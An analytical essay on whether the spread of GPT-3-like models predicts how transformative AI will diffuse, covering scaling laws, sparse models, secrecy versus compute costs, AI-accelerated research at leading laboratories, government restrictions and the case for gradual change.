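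People use more AI as its price falls. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of the work OpenAI's researchers get from coding agents has recently doubled about every month. When many copies of a model work on a problem together, how much they get done depends on the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once if they used the best models. A state that stole the weights of such a model but had 7% of the owner's chips could run only about 7% as many copies.

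More copies do not always bring proportionally more results. When a model makes k attempts at a problem and software can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds often follows

log(success rate) ≈ a × k^b,

where a and b are negative numbers that researchers fit to the data. The success rate approaches 100%, so a developer with many more chips gains less and less on that problem. Fogelson and colleagues cite Ord for similar evidence that METR's measure of task length improves much more slowly as a model spends more compute on each task. They leave open what happens when the richer developer uses its chips to do more tasks instead of spending more on each one. That is probably the more important case for TAI, since an economy or a research programme has a very large number of different tasks to do.

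The weights alone are therefore much less useful to someone who wants to transform an industry than to someone who wants to cause harm. A company that hopes to replace a million workers needs enough chips to produce a million workers' output, while a criminal looking for one flaw in a bank's software may need only a few copies of the model and some time. Cottier still recommended concentrating on development after revising his estimate, because a developer has to pay for training up front and gets nothing from half a training run, but can start running a model on a small scale and expand as money comes in. This reasoning still holds for a company with customers, but not for anyone who downloads or steals the finished weights, for whom chips are the only large cost left.

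## The scaling hypothesis and whether transformative AI will resemble GPT-3

The cost of training and running language models tells us about transformative AI (TAI) only if developers will train and run TAI in a similar way. Cottier's second reason for studying GPT-3 was that they might, especially if the scaling hypothesis is true. The argument has three steps:

1. Developers could produce TAI with essentially the methods of 2022, given more compute and data.
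2. TAI would therefore resemble the language models of 2022.
3. Similar systems spread in similar ways, so TAI would spread much as GPT-3-like models did.

Cottier gave reasons for the first two steps but more or less took the third for granted.

The meaning of the hypothesis depends on the word "essentially". The strong version is that the same methods would be enough, meaning the same type of network, trained to predict text. A weak version, which Cottier mentioned in a footnote, is only that TAI will come from the same broad paradigm of machine learning. The weak version is easier to believe but implies much less resemblance to GPT-3. For example, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero arguably belongs to the same paradigm, but it learned Go without any text.

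Some people hold a view in between. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thinks a future GPT plus "a few other things" could threaten humanity's existence. On that view, TAI would have a GPT-like model at its core, and its spread would depend partly on what the other things were.

### The original evidence

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a language model's loss depends on its size, data and compute. Loss is the model's average error at predicting text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average of this number over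 every token in a text. For a model of the best size, with enough text to train on, Kaplan and colleagues found that

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050,

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant, about 2.7 × 10^28 operations. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times as much lowers it by about 29%. These are poor returns, but they were remarkably regular over eight orders of magnitude. The design of the network mattered much less. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

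Brown and colleagues tested the trend by training eight models, the largest of which was GPT-3. The trend continued over another hundredfold increase in compute, with at most a slight departure. Some researchers had expected that making models bigger would stop improving results. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, doubling the size of the best earlier model had raised the score by only 1.5 percentage points. GPT-3 scored 86.4% after seeing a few examples, 18 points above the previous record.

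In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern gave an influential argument for a claim that is not obvious, that lower loss amounts to greater intelligence. A model learning to predict text first picks up the frequencies of letters, then spelling, then which words tend to occur together. After that, it can improve only by learning grammar, facts and eventually reasoning. These later lessons barely reduce the average loss. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", rather than guessing, would lower a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. But a reader would notice the difference at once, so a small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability.

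Gwern also explained why this argument had not seemed convincing before GPT-3. It implies that a good enough predictor would have to be intelligent, but not that anyone could train one. Training might take more text than exists, or the model might keep picking up superficial details without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 weakened these doubts, though by less than the essay suggests. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second appears to use natural logarithms. In the same units, the loss fell by only about a quarter.

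Predictable loss also doesn't make particular abilities predictable. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than six billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the full model got 80%. Nobody could have predicted this jump from the loss curve. So even if the scaling laws hold up to the scale of TAI, we can't use them to work out how much compute it would need. There is also no accepted explanation of why loss follows a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), so the case for extending the curve rests on the fact that it has held so far.

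### The correction of 2022

Part of the original advice was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending extra compute mainly on bigger models. With 100 times as much compute, they advised making the model about 29 times larger and training it on only 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by a factor of ten each in this example. They traced the difference partly to the learning rate schedule, which controls how much each training step changes a model's weights. The earlier study had used the same schedule for every model, however much text it trained on, and this made training on less text look worse than it was. It had also relied mostly on much smaller models.

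To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, over seven percentage points more than Gopher. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other groups have replicated the equal-growth rule, although one found that a model needs less text if the text is better.

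Supporters of scaling can count Chinchilla as a success, because it kept the same type of network and the same training goal. But it also shows that a method can improve a lot without a new type of network, so "essentially the same methods" has to allow for changes this large. The correction is also relevant to diffusion, because OpenAI's rivals had copied its mistake as well as its method. GPT-3, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG had between 175 and 530 billion parameters, but their developers trained all four on roughly 300 billion tokens.

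### Where the hypothesis stands in 2026

The best recent evidence for scaling comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), who argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques in modern AI mostly use intelligence that comes from training a predictor on vast amounts of data. He published the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. A modest improvement in prediction accompanied a huge gain in ability, as Gwern had expected.

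Progress on this measure has also sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since been falling by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Raschka takes OpenAI's data as confirmation that pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, is still yielding improvements.

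The data do not show that scale alone caused the improvement. OpenAI plotted loss against date, and Raschka would still like to see it plotted against compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator who thinks more efficient use of compute accounts for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Training on a larger share of code would also lower the loss on a test made of code. If better methods or better data explain most of the recent fall in loss, the fall is weak evidence for the strong scaling hypothesis, according to which developers don't need new methods.

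Pretraining loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now at Anthropic, makes this objection to Pachocki's measure. Kaplan writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning, in the second stage of training, teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The Japanese news site oaoage reproduces some of his figures for OpenAI's models in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), along with the models' scores on an index of general capability.

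| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly the best of the four at predicting text, but o3 scored 12 points higher. Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which improve their answers by spending extra compute on each one, without lowering the loss. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

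Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress there is that the loss doesn't measure. Among open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining, scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). He doubts that exactly the same figure would apply to closed models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that these caused the speedup.

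In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues had already warned that scaling pure prediction would probably reach a limit, and they suggested adding reinforcement learning, human judgments of what to aim for, and images. If "the same methods" means only predicting text, the leading developers no longer rely on the strong hypothesis. A defender could answer that reinforcement learning also improves with compute, and that it works only because it builds on what the model learned in pretraining. Both sides can accept all the evidence above and disagree only about what counts as the same method. For understanding diffusion, listing what another developer would have to copy is more useful than settling that disagreement.

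### What a 2026 model shares with GPT-3

Developers of closed models publish little about their designs, so an open-weight model is the easiest to compare with GPT-3. Moonshot released one, Kimi K2.5, in January 2026. Like GPT-3, it is a Transformer that was first trained to predict a huge quantity of text. The table lists the main differences.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | Kimi K2.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
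| Parameters | 175 billion | About 1 trillion |
| Parameters used for each token | All | About 32 billion |
| Training compute, in operations | 3.1 × 10^23 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| Pretraining data | 300 billion tokens of text | About 30 trillion tokens, including images |
| Further training | None | Reinforcement learning, including on tasks that software can check |
| In use | Continues a text | Reasons at length, uses tools, directs a team of copies |

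Kimi K2.5 is a sparse model, which means it uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. Many of its layers contain hundreds of small networks, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on about 100 times as much data as OpenAI used for GPT-3, but with less than a fifth as many active parameters. This is the opposite of what Kaplan and colleagues advised in 2020, and goes well beyond what Hoffmann and colleagues advised in 2022. One reason for this choice is that a model with fewer active parameters is cheaper to run.

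Cottier's definition of a GPT-3-like model covers only dense models, so it excludes DeepSeek-V3, R1, Kimi K2.5, and probably most of the leading open-weight models released later in 2026. It includes Llama 3.1 405B and the Swiss model Apertus, but neither is near the frontier any more. A reader who applies the definition strictly could conclude that GPT-3-like models no longer matter.

That would be too strict. Sparse models already existed in 2022, including two from Google with more than a trillion parameters, but Cottier left them out to keep his project manageable. He admitted the boundary was somewhat arbitrary and might exclude models that mattered for the same reasons as the ones he included. Sparse designs also looked less promising at the time than they turned out to be. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that the advantage of sparse models seemed to shrink at very large sizes, though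 they suspected the study behind this finding had underestimated that advantage.

Sparsity changes who can use a model. Stored at the same precision, a trillion parameters take up about 2,000 gigabytes, compared with 350 for GPT-3, although developers can compress them. But each token takes less than a fifth as many operations as it does with GPT-3. A company with thousands of customers can spread the cost of the memory over all of them, while someone who wants a single private copy still has to buy all the memory.

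The other additions change what a follower has to obtain. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks requires many problems and software that can mark the answers, which a collection of web pages does not provide. Tools and teams of agents need a harness, the program that lets a model run code, search the web or pass work to another copy. A harness is ordinary software, so a competent rival can probably write one without much compute. Raschka says pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. If he is right, the later additions depend on pretraining, the part of a 2026 model's development that most resembles GPT-3's. Kaplan's account suggests that reinforcement learning increasingly teaches skills that were never in the pretraining text. If so, the resemblance to GPT-3 will matter less as developers do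 more reinforcement learning.

So far, the additions have left the core in place. Whether TAI will keep that core depends partly on whether developers can use current methods to train models for work that software can't easily grade. Software can quickly test whether a program runs, but not whether a business plan or a theory is any good. If current methods are enough for such work, TAI could be a direct descendant of GPT-3. If not, TAI may require something that we can learn nothing about from the GPT-3 cases.

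Whether TAI resembles GPT-3 also depends less on the scaling hypothesis than the argument implies. Even if current methods could produce TAI, as the hypothesis holds, developers may get there sooner by a different method. TAI could also resemble GPT-3 in most respects if the hypothesis is false, because only one new component might be missing. Cottier separately expected some resemblance because text seems to be enough for a wide range of valuable work, including software development and research without physical experiments. This makes language models a natural starting point for TAI whether or not scale alone is enough.

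### Whether similar systems spread alike

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are a counterexample to the third step. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 nearly the same network design as GPT-2, but the public waited more than four times as long for a rough equivalent of GPT-3 than for one of GPT-2, largely because GPT-3 was far more expensive to train. We can infer little from a similar design unless we also know whether rivals understand the method and can pay for the compute.

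If scaling is enough to produce TAI, rivals already know roughly how to build it. Ganguli and colleagues describe how scaling laws turn trial and error into something closer to engineering, since a developer can calculate the cost of reaching a given loss before spending the money. This makes the investment less risky and attracts more developers. The main barriers are then finding money and skilled engineers, as Ganguli and colleagues expected.

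If TAI needs a new insight, the barrier is a lack of knowledge, which can disappear quickly. Unlike a data center, an idea can go to a rival with a researcher who changes jobs. Even knowing that something is possible helps. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought that the only secret of the atomic bomb worth keeping was that it could be built. He thought a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it.

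The method can be known or secret, and the compute can be cheap (affordable for a small company or a university) or costly. The table gives the closest precedent for each of the four combinations.

| | Cheap compute | Costly compute |
|---|---|---|
| Known method | Many developers follow within months (GPT-2) | Rich companies and states follow first, others as prices fall (GPT-3) |
| Secret method | Nobody follows at first, then many do at once (o1, for companies that already had a strong model) | One developer leads for longest, because rivals need both the secret and the money (the atomic bomb) |

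If the method were known and compute were cheap, TAI would be almost impossible to contain. This situation probably couldn't last, because somebody would already have built TAI. It could arise briefly if compute prices had just fallen far enough, or if most people had wrongly dismissed the method. Several groups would then probably succeed at about the same time.

If the method were known and compute were expensive, everyone could see TAI coming, and the order in which developers reached it would depend largely on their budgets. The first few developers might finish at about the same time because they would have been building in parallel. Everyone else would have to wait for compute prices to fall, distill a finished model, or get hold of its weights.

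The spread of transformative AI would be hardest to forecast if it depended on a secret method that needed little compute. The developer might keep its lead for years, or lose it in a week through one leaked document. DeepSeek could follow o1 within months partly because it already had a strong model to start from, V3, and mainly needed to work out the remaining step. For a group with no such model, o1 was as hard to replicate as any other leading system.

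If the method were secret and compute expensive, stealing the method would save a rival only part of the work, as it did for the Soviet Union with the atomic bomb, while stealing the weights would save nearly all of it.

GPT-3 mostly fits the case where methods are known and compute is expensive, since Cottier found access to compute to be the main obstacle. The fit is imperfect because in 2020 the method was public but its value was not widely accepted. Gwern described OpenAI as betting on an important truth that was effectively a secret, namely that scaling would work. The release of GPT-3 revealed it. Gwern wrongly doubted that many organisations would change course as a result, and at least a dozen models of the same kind followed within about two years.

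Whether a model counts as costly also depends on who is paying. GPT-3 was very expensive by the standards of academic research, but it took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had trained years before. Google could easily afford to train such a model, but EleutherAI could not.

A system can also move from one combination to another. Better chips and training made GPT-3's method cheap. The methods behind the best models of 2026 may be becoming more secret, if unpublished techniques explain why OpenAI's loss is falling seven times faster than before. So far, secret techniques have not kept the leaders ahead for long, since open-weight models still follow within months.

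An example with invented numbers illustrates how the scaling hypothesis affects a forecast. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that ten developers will have TAI within a year of the first. If the method is known, the forecaster puts the chance at 90% if compute is cheap and 20% if it is costly. If the method is secret, the chance is 50% if compute is cheap and 5% if it is costly. If scaling is enough, the method is known, but compute is very probably costly, say with 90% probability, so the overall chance is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90% = 27%. If TAI needs a secret insight, compute might be costly with 60% probability, so the overall chance is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 23%.

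On these numbers, a forecaster whose confidence in the scaling hypothesis rose from 30% to 80% would raise the forecast only from about 24% to 26%. Other numbers could make the change larger or reverse it, because a known method speeds up diffusion while expensive compute slows it down. Greater confidence in the hypothesis would still be a good reason to give GPT-3 more weight, since the developers who built similar models after it also knew the method and had to find the money to pay for compute.

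## How transformative AI could change its own spread

Anyone who forecasts the spread of TAI from that of GPT-3 assumes that TAI won't much change the conditions for its own spread. GPT-3 barely changed them. It could not help a rival's engineers divide a training run among thousands of chips, and the governments in Cottier's case studies funded models rather than restricting them. GPT-3 affected its own diffusion mainly by persuading other developers that large models were worth building. A system as important as the steam engine would probably change these conditions far more. Even if every pattern in the GPT-3 cases held until someone built TAI, those patterns might not hold much longer.

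Karnofsky's definition makes this likely but doesn't guarantee it. An AI that could replace human scientists in developing a crucial technology could probably do AI research too, and so speed up work on its own successors. But a surveillance system or a weapon could count as TAI without being useful for research, though governments would be very unlikely to ignore it. The definition also specifies how large the change must be but not how fast. The industrial revolution took generations, which gave other countries plenty of time to acquire the machines.

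### When the leader's research speeds up

Suppose a follower reaches every level of capability three months after the leader. AI then makes the leader's research five times faster, so the leader makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in fifteen. If the follower still reaches each level three months late, a chart of the lag won't change, although the gap in capability will be five times wider. Fifteen months is about as long as GPT-4 stayed ahead of every open-weight model.

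The follower can stay within three months of the leader only if its own research speeds up too. The table shows where the follower would be a year after the leader's research speeds up. The lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level.

| When the follower's research also becomes five times faster | Lag after a year | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
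| At the same time as the leader's | 18 days | 3 |
| Three months later | 3 months | 15 |
| Never | 10 months | 51 |

Faster research can therefore shorten the lag as well as lengthen it. If everyone speeds up together, the follower needs only 18 days to do work that used to take it three months. The outcome depends on how soon the follower gets tools as good as the leader's. If it can rent the leader's model, its situation is close to the first row, but if it has to build an equivalent or wait for somebody to publish one, its situation is closer to the second.

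The lag is the right figure for predicting when a second developer will have TAI, but a poor guide to how far ahead the first will be by then. Even in the second row, the gap stays at 15 months only if the leader's research stops getting faster. If the leader's research speed doubled every six months, and the follower's did the same three months later, the gap would also double every six months, while the lag would remain three months.

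A fivefold speed-up may be hard to achieve, because AI does not help equally with every part of the work. If a share p of the work becomes k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, their work as a whole goes only 1.8 times faster, and if the coding took no time at all, it would go twice as fast. Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes an argument of this kind about how much faster coding can speed up AI research, though some of his colleagues disagree with it. The limit is less strict if researchers can change how they work, for example by writing more code to save time on something else.

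Chips would also limit automated researchers, which still have to run experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes compute as a constraint that may matter more as others ease. A shortage of compute would hold back both leaders and followers, but followers more. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could run far fewer experiments, even with an identical AI researcher to design them. The shortage would probably make the gap grow more slowly without closing it.

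Automated research would also change Cottier's ranking of obstacles, in which engineering talent came second to compute. If an AI can do the engineers' work, anyone with its weights can run as many copies as their chips allow, so a shortage of talent becomes a shortage of compute. That would help a state or company with large data centers and little experience. It would also make stealing the weights more rewarding, because the thief could use the model to do further research.

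### How much AI is speeding up research now

AI already does a good deal of the work at the leading laboratories. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI calculated that its research department used 3.1 working days of agent effort for every human working day. Until June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. The company also said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

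In November, OpenAI also published estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

AI agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents' work a day, though OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development.

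These numbers measure how much work agents do, not how fast research advances. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than its figures for agents, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote. In the six months before September, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

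For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

The size of the speed-up is much less certain than its existence. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models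 from all developers, it got 1.4.

Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at roughly double the earlier pace, provided that AI research by AI could plausibly explain the increase. The company told potential investors that it might soon reach this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

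The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions sharply because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this a less than 4% chance of happening by November. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they roughly mean AI so capable that a company would rather do research with only its AIs than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

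Most of their simple extrapolations put this between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. When they ran their main model and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027. But the extrapolations are not independent, since several extend recent trends at the same company. Lifland and colleagues published the update five days after METR's report and warned that it might contain errors. Their forecast had just changed a lot because of one report, so it could easily change again.

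The lag before open-weight models catch up has not yet grown in response. Martin reports that in December AISI still put it at four to seven months for hacking. If the leaders have been advancing twice as fast for a year and the lag has barely changed, open-weight developers must have sped up by about as much. This is what the second row of the first table would predict for a smaller speed-up. A four-month lag now covers about eight months of progress at the old pace.

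One weakness of that inference is that METR's estimate includes models Anthropic had not released, while the measured lags cover only models the public can use.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper, sold access to it and let people post demonstrations. The developer of a much more capable system might do none of this with its best model. It could use that model for research and sell a weaker one.

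Developers have several reasons to keep a model to themselves. Chips used to serve customers can't be used for experiments at the same time. If a developer sells access to the model, rivals can distill it or use it to speed up their own research, which moves them from the second row of the table to the first. The more the model helps with research, the more the developer loses by selling rivals access.

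The main reason against withholding the best model is money. Anthropic spends around $10 billion a quarter on compute and can't pay for that without something to sell. Selling a weaker model might bring in enough, but only while no competitor offers a better one. A company with a small lead is therefore under pressure to release its best model. A company with a large lead could wait, and keeping its advances hidden would help it stay ahead.

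Some evidence suggests that AI companies' private models already matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration in AI progress is much clearer when Anthropic's internal models are included. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do. If so, a rival that gets an equally good model may still get much less research out of it. However, Wildeford's figure is a rough remark on social media, and a large company would have access to more compute than an ordinary member of the public.

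Adding Anthropic's most recent internal models raised the estimate of its speed-up only from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This suggests its private models were not yet very far ahead of the ones it sold, although outsiders can't say how long that will last.

The companies also protect what they know about automating research. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In 2026 Anthropic would not let an outside evaluator describe some of the redactions clearly, in case the description revealed sensitive information. By contrast, OpenAI published even GPT-3's training settings in 2020.

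But Anthropic did let METR publish the headline result. Rivals now know that a leading laboratory has probably doubled its pace, mostly with AI, and can use that to decide how much to spend on trying the same. GPT-3 had a similar effect on companies that doubted the value of scale. To keep this knowledge from rivals too, a developer would have to hide its results from evaluators, investors and the public, and no leading developer has yet tried this.

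### What governments might do

No government treated GPT-3 as a matter of national security on the scale of nuclear weapons. Governments would treat a system that threatened to change the balance of power differently, and in 2026 the American government began to intervene in who could use particular models. In June, according to Martin, it used its export-control rules to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. The order is hard to reconcile with former export-control official Kevin Wolf's view that sending queries to a model does not count as exporting it. It suggests that a government can find legal grounds to restrict access once it considers a model dangerous enough.

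The order did little to keep such capabilities secret for long. About five months later, people in any country could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. In AISI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, while Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in two. Kimi didn't refuse any of the tasks, and each of its successful attacks cost about $42. Two newer OpenAI models had already broken into AISI's hardest network, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 managed to do. Barring foreigners from one model can delay their access to its capabilities, but it doesn't stop foreign developers from building their own models.

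Governments may also try to control particular kinds of knowledge. Martin describes reports that the National Security Agency, the American intelligence agency responsible for codes, had pressed AI companies to curb research on breaking encryption. Anthropic then announced in December that it would stop all customers from using Claude for such work. These steps show that the government will act on systems well short of TAI, though none of them amounts to classifying a project or taking one over.

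Classifying the research would be a stronger measure. It would stop publication and make it harder for staff to change employers, both of which helped spread GPT-3's methods. It might also prevent the developer from selling access to the model, so rivals could no longer distill it. But spies could still steal the research, as Soviet spies stole the atomic bomb's design.

If a government seized a project, that would be a case of diffusion in Cottier's sense, and it would count as extortion if the government threatened the developer into handing over its system. The state would become the system's second owner, perhaps within days of its completion. Further spread might then slow down, or a rival state might put far more money into its own project. The GPT-3 cases don't help us decide which is more likely, because no state tried to seize one of the models.

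Governments and companies could also agree on limits. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies in September to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. Lifland and colleagues go further and want the whole industry to pause, and governments to follow with an international agreement. One of their reasons is that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and might get the weights.

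The effect of a slowdown on diffusion depends on who takes part. If the leader stops for three months, a follower three months behind will catch up if it keeps going at the leader's former pace. A pause that bound American companies but not Chinese ones would therefore narrow the gap, at least for followers that do not depend on copying the leaders' new models. A pause that bound everyone would leave the gap unchanged, but would still give thieves more time to steal what already existed.

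Limits are also hard to apply to chips that have other uses. In August 2026, OpenAI moved research on its Astra models into more secure systems because the models might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. OpenAI concluded that any discussion of pacing should also cover what happens to the compute that a restriction frees. An agreement that limited only the most capable models could leave developers free to use the same chips for models just below the limit, where followers would find it easier to catch up.

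OpenAI also wants the law to require companies to publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. That would give governments earlier warning, but it might also help rivals, which is the reason Anthropic gave for making cuts to METR's report. The law could require companies to publish the speed of their progress without the methods behind it, as in the published version of that report.

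### The case for gradual change

The arguments so far assume that a better AI system quickly gives its owner a great deal of power, or makes a government fear that it will. Kapoor and colleagues doubt this, because they expect organisations, laws and habits to set the pace of change. AI may find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to prepare for misuse rather than rely on stopping the models from spreading.

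On this view, the way AI spreads need not change sharply. A company with a much better model would still have to persuade hospitals, banks and government departments to use it, and its rivals would catch up in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor count even a technology as important as electricity as "normal", and TAI could in principle meet Karnofsky's definition in the same gradual way.

The argument is strong for most of the economy and weaker for AI research. A laboratory doesn't need a regulator's approval to give its own staff a better coding agent. The median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, used them only modestly at the start of 2026 but was using more than $600 worth a day by mid-August. The institutions that slow adoption elsewhere evidently did little to slow it there, and a leading laboratory could get far ahead in research before anyone outside had changed how they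 work.

Kapoor and colleagues' second argument applies directly to research. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks that software can check and open-ended ones, such as choosing a good question and recognising an interesting answer. In their first tests, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected research papers written by AI agents. This fits OpenAI's finding that agents do very little high-level planning. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers only well-specified tasks, so both sides can accept it. The two sides disagree about whether better versions of the same tools can automate the rest of a laboratory's work.

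Repeated tests of open-ended research would help to settle this, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to rerun theirs regularly with better models. If agents begin to produce work that expert reviewers accept, the forecast of an automated researcher in 2027 or 2028 becomes much more credible. If they keep failing while their scores on short tasks rise, the work humans still have to do will limit how fast a leader can extend its lead.

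### How close to TAI the GPT-3 cases still apply

The GPT-3 cases remain useful as long as followers can get tools about as good as the leader's within a few months and governments let developers sell and publish most of what they build. Both conditions seem to hold at the end of 2026, with some exceptions. AI has probably doubled the pace of research in at least one company, and developers of open-weight models have so far kept up. The June order and the restricted release of Mythos show how the second condition could fail.

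The cases would be much less useful once AI did most of the research at a leading laboratory and rivals could not obtain a comparable system. This could happen some time before TAI, because a system might excel at AI research but still be unable to do most other jobs. If Lifland and colleagues are right, forecasters may be able to rely on the old pattern for only about another year. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the pattern could last much longer and change gradually.

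This is a problem for Cottier's argument that the way AI spreads is more likely to persist if TAI arrives soon. The argument is reasonable if TAI comes early because scaling works well. But if TAI comes early because AI has taken over AI research, that same automation is also the most likely thing to change how AI spreads. A forecaster who expects TAI in 2028 because of automated research should be less confident that the current pattern will persist than one who expects it in 2032 after steady growth in compute.

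Different parts of the GPT-3 evidence would also stop being useful at different times. The lags would probably become misleading first, because a follower could be three months behind in time but more than a year behind in capability. Published papers have already become less important and would become even less so. The need for compute should last longest, since an automated researcher needs chips to run on and more chips for its experiments. A forecaster who expects research to speed up greatly should therefore pay less attention to how many months DeepMind or Meta took to follow OpenAI, and more to who has enough chips to run an automated laboratory.
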